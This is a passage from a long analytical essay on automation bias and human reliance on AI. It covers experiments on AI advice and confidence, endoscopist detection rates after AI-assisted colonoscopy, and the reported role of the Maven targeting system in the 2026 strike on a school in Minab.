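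The experiment had no group without AI, so it also cannot show that wrong advice raised anyone's confidence. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) do show this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked people about small visual details in films and offered some of them advice from an AI that was almost always wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, with 812 participants, access to the AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 and cut correct answers from 28 to 10 percent. Declining to answer is another useful sign of doubt, and the share of questions on which people did so fell from 17 to 1 percent.

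People also seem to adopt the machine's own confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict incomes with an AI that displayed its confidence. The participants' own confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed there when they went back to working alone. The effect was weaker when they learned immediately whether each answer was correct. Feedback mattered even more in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), where people without it found a model that was always wrong as persuasive as one that was always right. An operator identifying objects from a drone may get no such feedback for hours, if at all.

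### Fast and slow advice

In a follow-up, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), Baker, Hinton and colleagues varied when the AI gave its advice. Seventeen people did the same task in dim light with two versions of the AI. One coloured the aiming mark immediately, and the other waited about a second or more, which gave operators time to look at the object first.

| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
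| Delay before the advice | None | About 0.9 to 1.6 seconds |
| How often the AI was right | 78% | 90% |
| Individual accuracy, AI right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Individual accuracy, AI wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Accuracy of eight people, AI wrong | 74.1% | 100.0% |

The researchers conclude that operators blindly comply with immediate advice, while delayed advice creates a conflict they can often resolve. This is plausible because people usually trust a more reliable system more. If only reliability mattered, operators should have made more mistakes when the slower, more reliable AI erred, but they made fewer. However, the experiment changed speed and reliability together, so it cannot separate their effects.

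The perfect team score also calls for caution because an AI that is right 90 percent of the time makes only about 15 errors in 150 trials. Baker and colleagues attribute the teams' recovery to less correlated errors, but even fully independent errors can't explain all of it. If eight people were each right 61.1 percent of the time and erred independently, a simple majority vote would be right only about 73 percent of the time. The follow-up gave quicker answers more weight, which may explain part of the difference. The weighting also means that its team scores are not comparable with the 42.6 percent in the first experiment. The two papers describe their participants identically, down to the average age, so the second may not have used new participants.

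### Weighting operators by their brain signals

Baker and colleagues propose bypassing the operators' stated answers. In the first experiment, they trained software separately on each operator's brain activity in the 0.8 seconds after the aiming mark appeared. The software produced its own answer and a measure of certainty for each operator, and the team's decision combined these.

The idea is based on brain activity recorded about a quarter of a second after the mark appeared. Activity towards the back of the head differed between targets and other objects, even on trials where the operator went on to follow the wrong advice. The researchers infer that these operators' brains had registered the object correctly and that the error arose later, as they decided. If so, the brain signal provides evidence about the object that is not yet influenced by the AI.

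The brain signals helped most when the AI was wrong, raising the accuracy of eight-person teams from 42.6 to 68.3 percent. Those teams still misjudged almost one object in three. The best person in each team averaged 82.6 percent, although a real team would not know in advance who that was. Across all trials, adding brain signals to stated confidence raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. In the follow-up, brain signals raised the accuracy of eight-person teams with the fast AI from 74.1 to 81.8 percent when it was wrong, and that of four-person teams with the slow AI from 85.9 to 92.8 percent.

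Seventeen people are too few to show that the method would work for most operators. The more than 11.7 million simulated team decisions in the papers reshuffle the same people's answers to the same objects, so they add no new evidence. The first paper describes applying each person's finished software to all of that person's usable trials, apparently including some it was trained on, which would make it look more accurate than it is. The follow-up used only predictions on trials held back from training, which is a better test.

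A working unit would face further obstacles. Each operator would have to wear an electrode cap and complete many practice trials with known answers. After the session, the researchers removed interference from eye movements and muscles by hand, and they discarded data from three of the 20 participants, partly because of poor recordings. Participants only watched the drone fly, but a real operator might also have to steer it. Nobody has yet tested the method on a live team, which Baker and colleagues name as the next step.

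### Letting some operators judge first

A cheaper way to get evidence that the AI has not influenced is to hide its output from some of the team. In the three-operator example, suppose two people decide without seeing the advice and remain 80 percent accurate, while the third sees it. When the AI is wrong, the majority is right if both of the first two are right, or if one of them is right and the third agrees:

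0.8² + (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.64 + 0.096 = 0.736, or 73.6 percent.

That compares with 21.6 percent when all three see the advice. Over all cases, with the AI wrong on one in five, accuracy returns to 89.6 percent. But when the AI is right, hiding the advice lowers accuracy from 98.4 percent to 93.6, so it becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves.

The example assumes that people do as well on cases that are hard for the AI as on any others, which real data contradict. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used ten existing datasets to test a related method in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement. It was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. But when the AI was wrong, it did about 12 points worse, partly because no second person was consulted if the first made the same mistake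 as the AI. When the first person disagreed with a wrong AI, the second sided with the AI more than half the time, even without seeing its answer. Because the AI has a vote, this method protects less against AI errors than a vote among people who have not seen the AI's advice.

Operators could also decide before they see the advice, as the clinicians in Nairobi did. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes earlier studies in which people made better decisions this way. However, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) warns that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to good advice as well as bad. Drone operators hardly have time for two decisions in 2.5 seconds per object, so dividing the team suits their task better.

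Hiding the screen may not keep operators' judgments independent if they all learned the job from the same AI. In *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. AI help during training made novices more accurate, even when they later worked without it, but those who had it shared more errors than novices who had AI help only while doing the task.

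## Colonoscopy: worse detection after the AI is switched off

In the nursing and drone experiments, people made their mistakes while the AI's wrong answer was on the screen. A study of four Polish clinics suggests that AI can also affect decisions made without it. On days when the AI was off, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in fewer patients than they had before the clinics began using it.

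### What the AI marks and what clinics count

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then checks the lining for growths called polyps while drawing the tube back out. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so removing them helps prevent cancer. Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. It sometimes marks normal tissue, so the endoscopist decides whether each box contains a real polyp.

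The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. An endoscopist who finds adenomas in 28 of 100 patients has a rate of 28 percent, whether each of those patients had one or five. Higher rates are associated with better protection against bowel cancer. The rate also depends on the patients, because adenomas are more common in men and older people.

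### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used records from centres that had introduced AI in late 2021 for a trial. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived, so that the endoscopists could get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

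| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

After endoscopists began using AI, their detection rate without it fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The rate fell at all four centres. Even with the AI on, the endoscopists did no better than before.

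Comparing only the colonoscopies done after AI was introduced would suggest that it raised detection from 22.4 to 25.3 percent. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that many randomised trials make the same flawed comparison, because the endoscopists who examine the comparison group without AI also use it on other patients. If their unassisted work has got worse, the trials overstate the benefit of AI.

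A change in how endoscopists search would affect patients whose video the software never analysed. It would also be harder to trace than bad advice such as a misleading risk score, which an investigator can find in the affected patient's records before asking whether the nurse followed it. Making the software more accurate would not prevent this change, and might give doctors more reason to leave the searching to the software.

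### Why endoscopists might find less

Detection may get worse because endoscopists get used to waiting for the AI's boxes and search the screen less actively. *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022) tracked endoscopists' eyes as they watched 29 short colonoscopy videos, once with the boxes and once without. With the boxes, their gaze travelled about 6 percent less overall and about 11 percent less in videos without a polyp. They also mistook normal tissue for a polyp more often. But they found just as many real polyps, typically 16 of 17, and the experiment did not test whether the change in gaze lasted after the boxes were removed.

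Where endoscopists look affects what they find. In a Japanese randomised trial of 400 patients, described by the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) in *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, a tone signalled whether endoscopists were looking towards the edges of the screen. The adenoma detection rate was 53.3 percent with this guidance and 39.2 percent without it. A lasting change in gaze could therefore explain a fall like the Polish one, but nobody tracked the Polish endoscopists' eyes.

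Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI leaves doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, but their study did not measure motivation. They cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. The parallel is partial, because the Polish endoscopists could see that the AI was off and had no reason to expect help.

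A change of habit or attention seems more likely than deskilling, meaning an actual loss of ability. Deskilling would follow from Bainbridge's argument about unused skills, but it is hard to believe that people with decades of experience lost ability after only three months, especially since they still did 47 percent of their procedures without AI. Budzyń and colleagues write that such experienced endoscopists' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They use this to argue that other trends did not cause the fall in detection, but it counts equally against deskilling.

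Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a reply also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable interpretation called skill reallocation. Endoscopists who trust the AI to spot polyps may spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They consider this safe as long as clinics preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish data show only that endoscopists found adenomas in fewer patients, not that they redirected their effort in this way.

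### Other explanations for the fall

The Polish study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have caused the difference. The later patients were slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62), which would lower the detection rate, but more were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for sex and whether patients were over 60 barely changed the result. However, the researchers did not know why 37 percent of the patients had a colonoscopy, so they could not fully account for differences in risk.

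The number of procedures also rose, from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain that a heavier workload could have left doctors with less time or more fatigue. The increase came mainly from the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to examine more people from their waiting lists. These figures exclude screening, so the endoscopists' total workload may have risen by less. But people from the waiting lists may also have had fewer adenomas to find.

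The study had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether they were rushing. The lower detection rate with the AI on could mean that the AI made up for only part of a decline in the doctors' own searching, or that a change in patients or workload reduced detection on all days.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists a further objection, that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. The objection is weak for the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop was about the same proportion as the drop in the main rate, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The objection is much stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, whose average number was almost unchanged. If the endoscopists searched less well, they seem to have missed mainly less serious growths.

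The largest falls occurred at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates. Their endoscopists may have had more to lose, but unusually high rates in autumn would also tend to be followed by more ordinary ones in winter. Everyone in the study was experienced, so it cannot show what happens to trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found better results among endoscopists who had first trained with AI, but studied only six people (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*).

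In their reply to the published letters, the Polish researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials. That description is fair because the study cannot establish that AI caused the fall in detection, although the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

### Later studies that found no decline

A Norwegian trial followed 13 endoscopists before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

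| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, but the experienced group's result is compatible with a fall of about five points. Those endoscopists also gained nothing from the AI while it was on, so they may have paid it little attention and had little reason to change how they worked.

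Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish endoscopists were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. A decline in unassisted detection might therefore fade once endoscopists stop using AI altogether. This would reconcile the two studies, but neither tested it.

A Japanese hospital provides a closer comparison because its endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI. The hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) tracked detection there for three years, using 4,712 matched procedures. Detection without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who had started with high detection rates improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring but noted that the study covered one centre and that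 its team included developers of the AI. Endoscopists may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East raised a different worry about the same data. Endoscopists found invasive cancer in 1.8 percent of patients without AI but only 0.7 percent with it, and Henry and East suggested that the boxes draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that there were only 47 cancers in all, and that they averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference. It argued that unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely cause. The size of the cancers supports the reply but does not rule out distraction.

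As of October 2026, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* had found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The trial most likely to settle whether using AI causes deskilling would randomly assign endoscopists to start using AI or continue without it, then compare the two groups on days when neither has it.

### Weighing the loss against the gain

Detection usually rises when the AI is on. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of more than 30,000 participants in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 percent. Detection of advanced growths rose much less, from 11.5 to 12.7 percent. The gain is smaller in some settings. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* reports a randomised trial in centres that already had high detection rates. The trial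 did not find a significantly higher rate with AI, and most of the extra adenomas were tiny.

Whether the gain outweighs a loss like the one in Poland depends on how often a clinic uses AI. As a rough calculation, suppose AI raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points when it is on and lowers it by 6 when it is off. The clinic's overall detection rate then rises if it uses AI in more than about 43 percent of procedures, because 0.43 × 8 ≈ 0.57 × 6. But if detection in the trials' comparison groups had already fallen by 6 points, the gain over the original rate would be only 2 points, and the clinic would need to use AI in more than 75 percent of procedures (0.75 × 2 = 0.25 × 6).

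Worse detection without AI matters even at a clinic that always uses it, because its endoscopists would still have to work alone when the equipment failed or they moved to a hospital without it. If they search less actively, they may also be less likely to find polyps that the AI misses, which would weaken the independent check they are supposed to provide.

### Why a decline could go unnoticed

An endoscopist who misses an adenoma gets no warning. The bowel looks healthy, the patient receives a normal result, and any cancer that develops may not appear for years.

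Individual endoscopists would struggle to notice a change in their own results. Those in the Polish study averaged about 42 colonoscopies each in the three months before AI was introduced. At the original detection rate, an endoscopist would find adenomas in about 12 of those patients, and at the lower rate in about nine. Chance alone often shifts such a count by three.

By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, a clinic would need about 820 unassisted procedures before introducing AI and 820 after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. At the rate procedures were done in the Polish study before AI, one centre would need about a year in each period to reach that number, and a single endoscopist almost five years. A clinic that used AI for every patient would have no unassisted procedures to count. The fall in the Polish study was found because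 the AI was already being switched off on certain days for a trial.

In a survey reported by AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, a quarter of 124 endoscopists in the US veterans' health system worried about relying on AI too much. Their answers cannot show whether anyone's detection has changed, or whose, because that requires measuring it.

### AI-free practice and regular measurement

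Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that clinics schedule practice with the AI off, in routine work or simulation, and track performance with and without AI separately. If a clinic combined the figures, worse unassisted detection could look like only a small change in its overall rate.

Going by the meta-analysis of more than 30,000 participants, AI-free sessions would leave about eight more patients per 100 with an undetected adenoma than sessions with AI. The difference between days with and without AI at the Polish centres implies about three more per 100. Most of these adenomas would probably be small. Using recorded videos instead would avoid the risk to patients, but endoscopists would not practise moving the camera to expose hidden areas.

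It is unclear how much such practice would help. Aviation and nuclear power already have rules requiring recent practice, but according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), no evidence isolates whether changing the amount of practice affects people's later ability to detect problems on their own, or how long it takes to restore that ability. The paper also describes a regulator that encouraged practice to counter skill loss, but its auditor found that nobody was measuring how much practice took place.

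If AI did cause the fall in detection in the Polish study, it did so even though the endoscopists were already working without it almost half the time, so switching it off now and then would probably not be enough to prevent such a fall. Practice without AI might work better with feedback, such as a review of missed polyps or the tones that guided endoscopists' eyes in Japan.

Software may make regular measurement cheaper. Northwestern University's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) describes a tool that assesses colonoscopies from video. A clinic would still need to perform some procedures without AI assistance and have a person review at least some of those, because the assessment AI could miss the same polyps as the detection AI.

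## The Maven targeting system and the strike on a school in Minab

A second check adds little if it relies on the same faulty information as the first. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The target had passed through several stages of human review, but the military's main database still listed the building as part of the naval compound next door, years after it had become a school.

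US planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose and attack targets. People familiar with the operation disagree about how much the system contributed to the mistake. Much of the evidence comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, because the Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings.

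### From labelling drone video to proposing strikes

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts review drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the project's first job as sorting video of Middle Eastern battlegrounds and picking out possible militant hideouts. Google was an early partner but pulled out after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, according to Democracy Now!, and Palantir took over.

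Even labelling can shape an attack. Drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Most US surveillance was focused on al-Baghdadi's compound when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. The only survivor said the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but such a detection does not establish who is inside.

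Palantir then expanded the system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that commanders who once consulted eight or nine systems could now work from one. Maven merges more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. In late 2024 the system gained Anthropic's language model Claude, which scans and summarises documents. Klare reported that by May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had recruited other AI companies.

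The additions reach all four stages of automation, though people still share the later ones.

| What Maven does | Stage | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Labels objects in drone video | Information analysis | Judge what the object means |
| Merges radar, satellite, drone and communications data | Information acquisition and analysis | Interpret the combined picture |
| Lists possible targets and ranks them by importance | Decision-making, in part | Approve, reject or reorder them |
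| Proposes a unit, a weapon and a direction of attack | Decision-making, in part | Choose a plan |
| Lets a commander set the plan in motion from the same screen | Action implementation, in part | Authorise and launch the strike |
| Reviews damage reports and produces a new target list | Information analysis, then decision-making | Approve the next targets |

Maven has thus moved from helping people understand a scene to helping them choose what to do about it, the step where the laboratory evidence on automation failures looked most worrying. A person approves each strike, so Maven's formal authority has hardly changed, and most of these functions would be Level 1B (assistance with a choice) on EASA's aviation scale. But the software may have compiled the list of options that person chooses from and suggested their order.

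Every regional command in the US military was using Maven by March 2026. That month, a memo described in Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) set out plans to give it stable funding.

### A record that nobody updated

The school building had once been part of a compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, a fence went up between the school and the compound, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. Someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school also had an online presence for years.

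An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the tool was not connected to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

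Officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates for the strike from this outdated data, according to the preliminary finding of the military's inquiry, which the New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March. The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the data, and officials told the newspaper they did not yet know why nobody had double-checked it.

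There may have been a warning before the strike. Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had bypassed database alerts warning that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. Aydogan (2026) reported in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. Checking missile launchers first makes sense because they may have moved, but a building can also stop being a military target.

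If CNN's sources are right, there was a warning at at least one point in the chain, and people went ahead despite it. The receiver on the *Royal Majesty* also marked its own data as invalid, but there the next piece of software ignored the marker. The warning at Minab may have been of little use. If most records of fixed sites were old, an alert on nearly all of them would not have helped a commander find the one that had become a school. Nobody has said publicly how many records carried an alert.

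Military procedure also includes an optional step, target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. The Decoder notes that it is unclear whether Centcom took this step.

### The first day of strikes

The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that the White House's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 candidate targets within days, according to The New Indian Express.

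The Minab site entered Maven with its old classification and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. It then went through the kill chain, the steps from intelligence to weapon launch, which traditionally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. A letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth refers to the school's place on "lists of verified targets".

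Centcom's civilian-protection team might have asked a different question about the Minab site, but nobody from the team reviewed it, partly because of staff cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning, the Los Angeles Times reported. The Pentagon had built up such teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. Hegseth cut them by about 90 percent, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Their reviews were never compulsory but had become routine.

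It is uncertain whether a review would have saved the school. The teams mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, which might have revealed the playground. But they could also have relied on the Pentagon's no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, which a former official told the Associated Press was known to be out of date. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that the cuts stopped one office's work on updating the list. Israel, which was fighting the same war, could also have checked the target, but two Israeli officials told the Washington Post (2026) that nobody had cross-checked it with their military.

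On the morning of the strike, staff at the school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and called parents to collect their children, and some families came in time. Officials cited by Bloomberg say two Tomahawk missiles then hit the school and its grounds, but the Associated Press could not verify the number.

Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Amnesty International also gives 156, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in conflicts, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168.

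The highest figure comes from Iranian state media, which, according to Cohen, reported 168 children and 14 adults dead. The Associated Press, however, says state media gave 168 as the total death toll. Confusion between the number of children and the total could explain much of the gap, and the range from 156 to 168 has the best support.

### What each account of Maven's role requires

Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg in September 2026 that some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why.

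Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. In October, its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the Bloomberg report was wrong and that human error was the likely cause, but he advised waiting for the final investigation, according to Asianet Newsable.

An earlier Semafor article from March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), also blamed people. Albergotti wrote that the compound was probably on a list analysts had compiled over decades. His sources, who included former military officials, said AI was mostly designed to help find unknown or moving targets, which the school was not.

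| Account | What would have to be true | What the public record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's officials: staff relied on Maven too much | Someone left out a check because they thought Maven did it, and that check would have revealed the school | Who left out which check, and what they had learned about Maven |
| Palantir: no evidence of a software fault | Maven passed on the record with any date and warning intact, and nobody had promised that it would detect stale data | What Maven displayed for this target, and its training material |
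| Semafor's sources: people were to blame | Analysts listed the site and failed to correct it, and Maven's ranking and speed did not affect the later reviews | Whether the site would have been a first-day target without Maven |
| CNN's sources: commanders bypassed warnings | A warning covered this record and reached the people who approved the strike | The warning, and who saw it |

Several of these accounts can be true together. Palantir's denial concerns what its product was supposed to do, while the officials in Bloomberg's report were describing what users thought it did. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. "Human error" does not rule out a role for the software either, because trusting software to do a check that it does not do is both a human error and a case of automation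 bias.

The Bloomberg and CNN reports are harder to reconcile. The staff in Bloomberg's report who waited for Maven to flag old data presumably did not know how old it was, while the commanders in CNN's report had been told. The reports may describe different people at different stages, but only a detailed account of who saw what could confirm that.

Albergotti's claim that analysts made the first mistake is well supported. The label was wrong before Maven received it, whereas a chatbot wrote the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship. But Albergotti was writing six months before officials described Maven's recommendation of the site, and their account weakens his claim that AI was an unlikely culprit. He also argues, plausibly, that AI could have prevented the strike, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, but nobody seems to have run such a check.

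There is not enough public evidence to tell whether the missiles would have hit the school without Maven. Officers with older tools would have used the same database, and target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. But slower planning might have produced a shorter target list for the first day, and a lower-priority fixed site could have waited for new imagery.

The inquiry could supply some of it. A general from outside Centcom submitted the findings in April, according to Cohen. In October, Crust News relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the findings until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. The same report said the inquiry blames flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI. The findings had not been released by early December.

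Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported that a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission also said that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The State Department does not consider the UN report credible. An attacker must verify a target whether or not software contributed to the error, so the mission's conclusion does not depend on the dispute over Maven.

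### How a merged display can hide the age of a record

Besides a label such as "naval facility", a target record may include who supplied the label, when someone last checked it and whether it needs review. To put many sources on one map, engineers have to convert them to a common format and match the entries that refer to the same place. Each conversion can remove these extra details or hide them until an operator clicks to see them. A site that someone last checked ten years ago may then have the same symbol as a radar station detected ten minutes ago.

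Merging can also produce the false confirmation seen on the *Royal Majesty*, because a map, a target list and a written summary will agree if they all use the same database entry. Live data adds to the problem, because a recent image of the base next door can make the whole compound seem recently checked.

The missing date matters more on a long list. If one military site in 200 changed to civilian use each year (an invented rate), about five of 1,000 records that are a year old would be wrong, compared with about 49 of 1,000 that are ten years old (1,000 × (1 − 0.995¹⁰) ≈ 49). An officer who can see the dates knows which records to check first, but without the dates all the records look equally reliable.

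Many reviewers in sequence do not make up for this if they all check only the same entry. Confidence can then stay high at each stage because nobody has brought in new information.

The Pentagon has not disclosed what Maven's screen showed for the Minab strike, so it is unknown whether the display hid anything. The date and any alert may have been clearly visible. Merged displays in general can hide a record's age, which would explain why staff expected the software to flag stale data.

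### What a review can consist of when time is short

Maven makes preparing targets much faster. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that staff took hours to draw up a list of proposed targets in past conflicts, but that before the attack on Iran, much of that work took several minutes. Sankar has said that one person can now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is a reduction from 4,000 working hours to four.

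To check whether a building is still a military site, an analyst has to find older and newer images, compare them, look in other databases and perhaps search the web. This work has not become a thousand times faster. If the number of targets rises and the number of reviewers does not, reviewers have to spend less time on each target.

If 20 review teams worked around the clock on 1,000 targets, they would have about 86 minutes per target over three days, or about 29 minutes over one day. Ten teams would have about 14 minutes per target over one day. An hour and a half might be enough to compare images from different years. In 14 minutes, a team can confirm that the coordinates match the record, that the listed type of site is a lawful target and that the weapon suits the building.

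The Minab site would have passed all three of those quick checks, because they test whether the plan fits the record, and the record was wrong. Under time pressure, reviewers can remain in the process but stop asking whether the record is true and check only whether the paperwork is consistent. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House has warned that approval could become "a mere formality", as Klare reported.

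The procedure for finding changes also relied on reviewers to suspect a change first. Reviewers look over targets in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, Albergotti explains, they can send the site for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. That comparison might well have exposed the new fence and entrances, but reviewers had little reason to suspect a change without older images beside the new ones.

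Slow preparation may also have had an unplanned benefit. People who spend hours on a target by hand can notice things they were not looking for, such as play markings on the ground. Software that assembles the same target package in minutes removes those chances.

Sankar argues the opposite, that AI tools make safety checks and verification more consistent. The tools could do that, and officers could spend the hours they save on closer review. The software doesn't compel them to approve targets faster. But in February 2026 the order was for a huge first strike, and officers seem to have used the time saved to approve more targets. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of one every four minutes.

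There were also too few specialists to handle that volume. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told reporters that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He does not consider the shortage an excuse, and says a command must still verify its intelligence.

### The checks added after the strike

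Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Sankar described them as AI that double-checks work "outside the process that we own".

Whether these checks are independent depends on the information they use, which neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has publicly described. An AI that reads only the target database could detect a ten-year-old entry or contradictory fields, but not a school missing from the database. At Minab, access to the tool containing the analyst's 2019 note would have been enough to find the school, but only because one analyst had happened to write that note.

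Recent satellite images and public sources would be a stronger check because they do not depend on the military's old label. According to The Decoder, some targeting specialists have proposed automatically comparing target data with services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Public maps also contain errors, and an enemy could invent a school to protect a base, so a mismatch should only prompt an investigation.

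Before the strike, staff who thought that Maven would flag stale data were apparently wrong. The new functions flag some of it, which may make staff less likely to check for themselves. Testing officers and the software together on outdated records, including some that the new checks miss, would show whether they catch more errors than before.

### Civilian harm in Somalia after Maven arrived

The Minab strike alone cannot show whether AI makes bombing more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Shabibi looked for a broader answer in Somalia, where Maven arrived at an airbase in December 2017, according to Manson's book. In an analysis for Airwars published in November 2026, Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after AI entered US targeting, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it.

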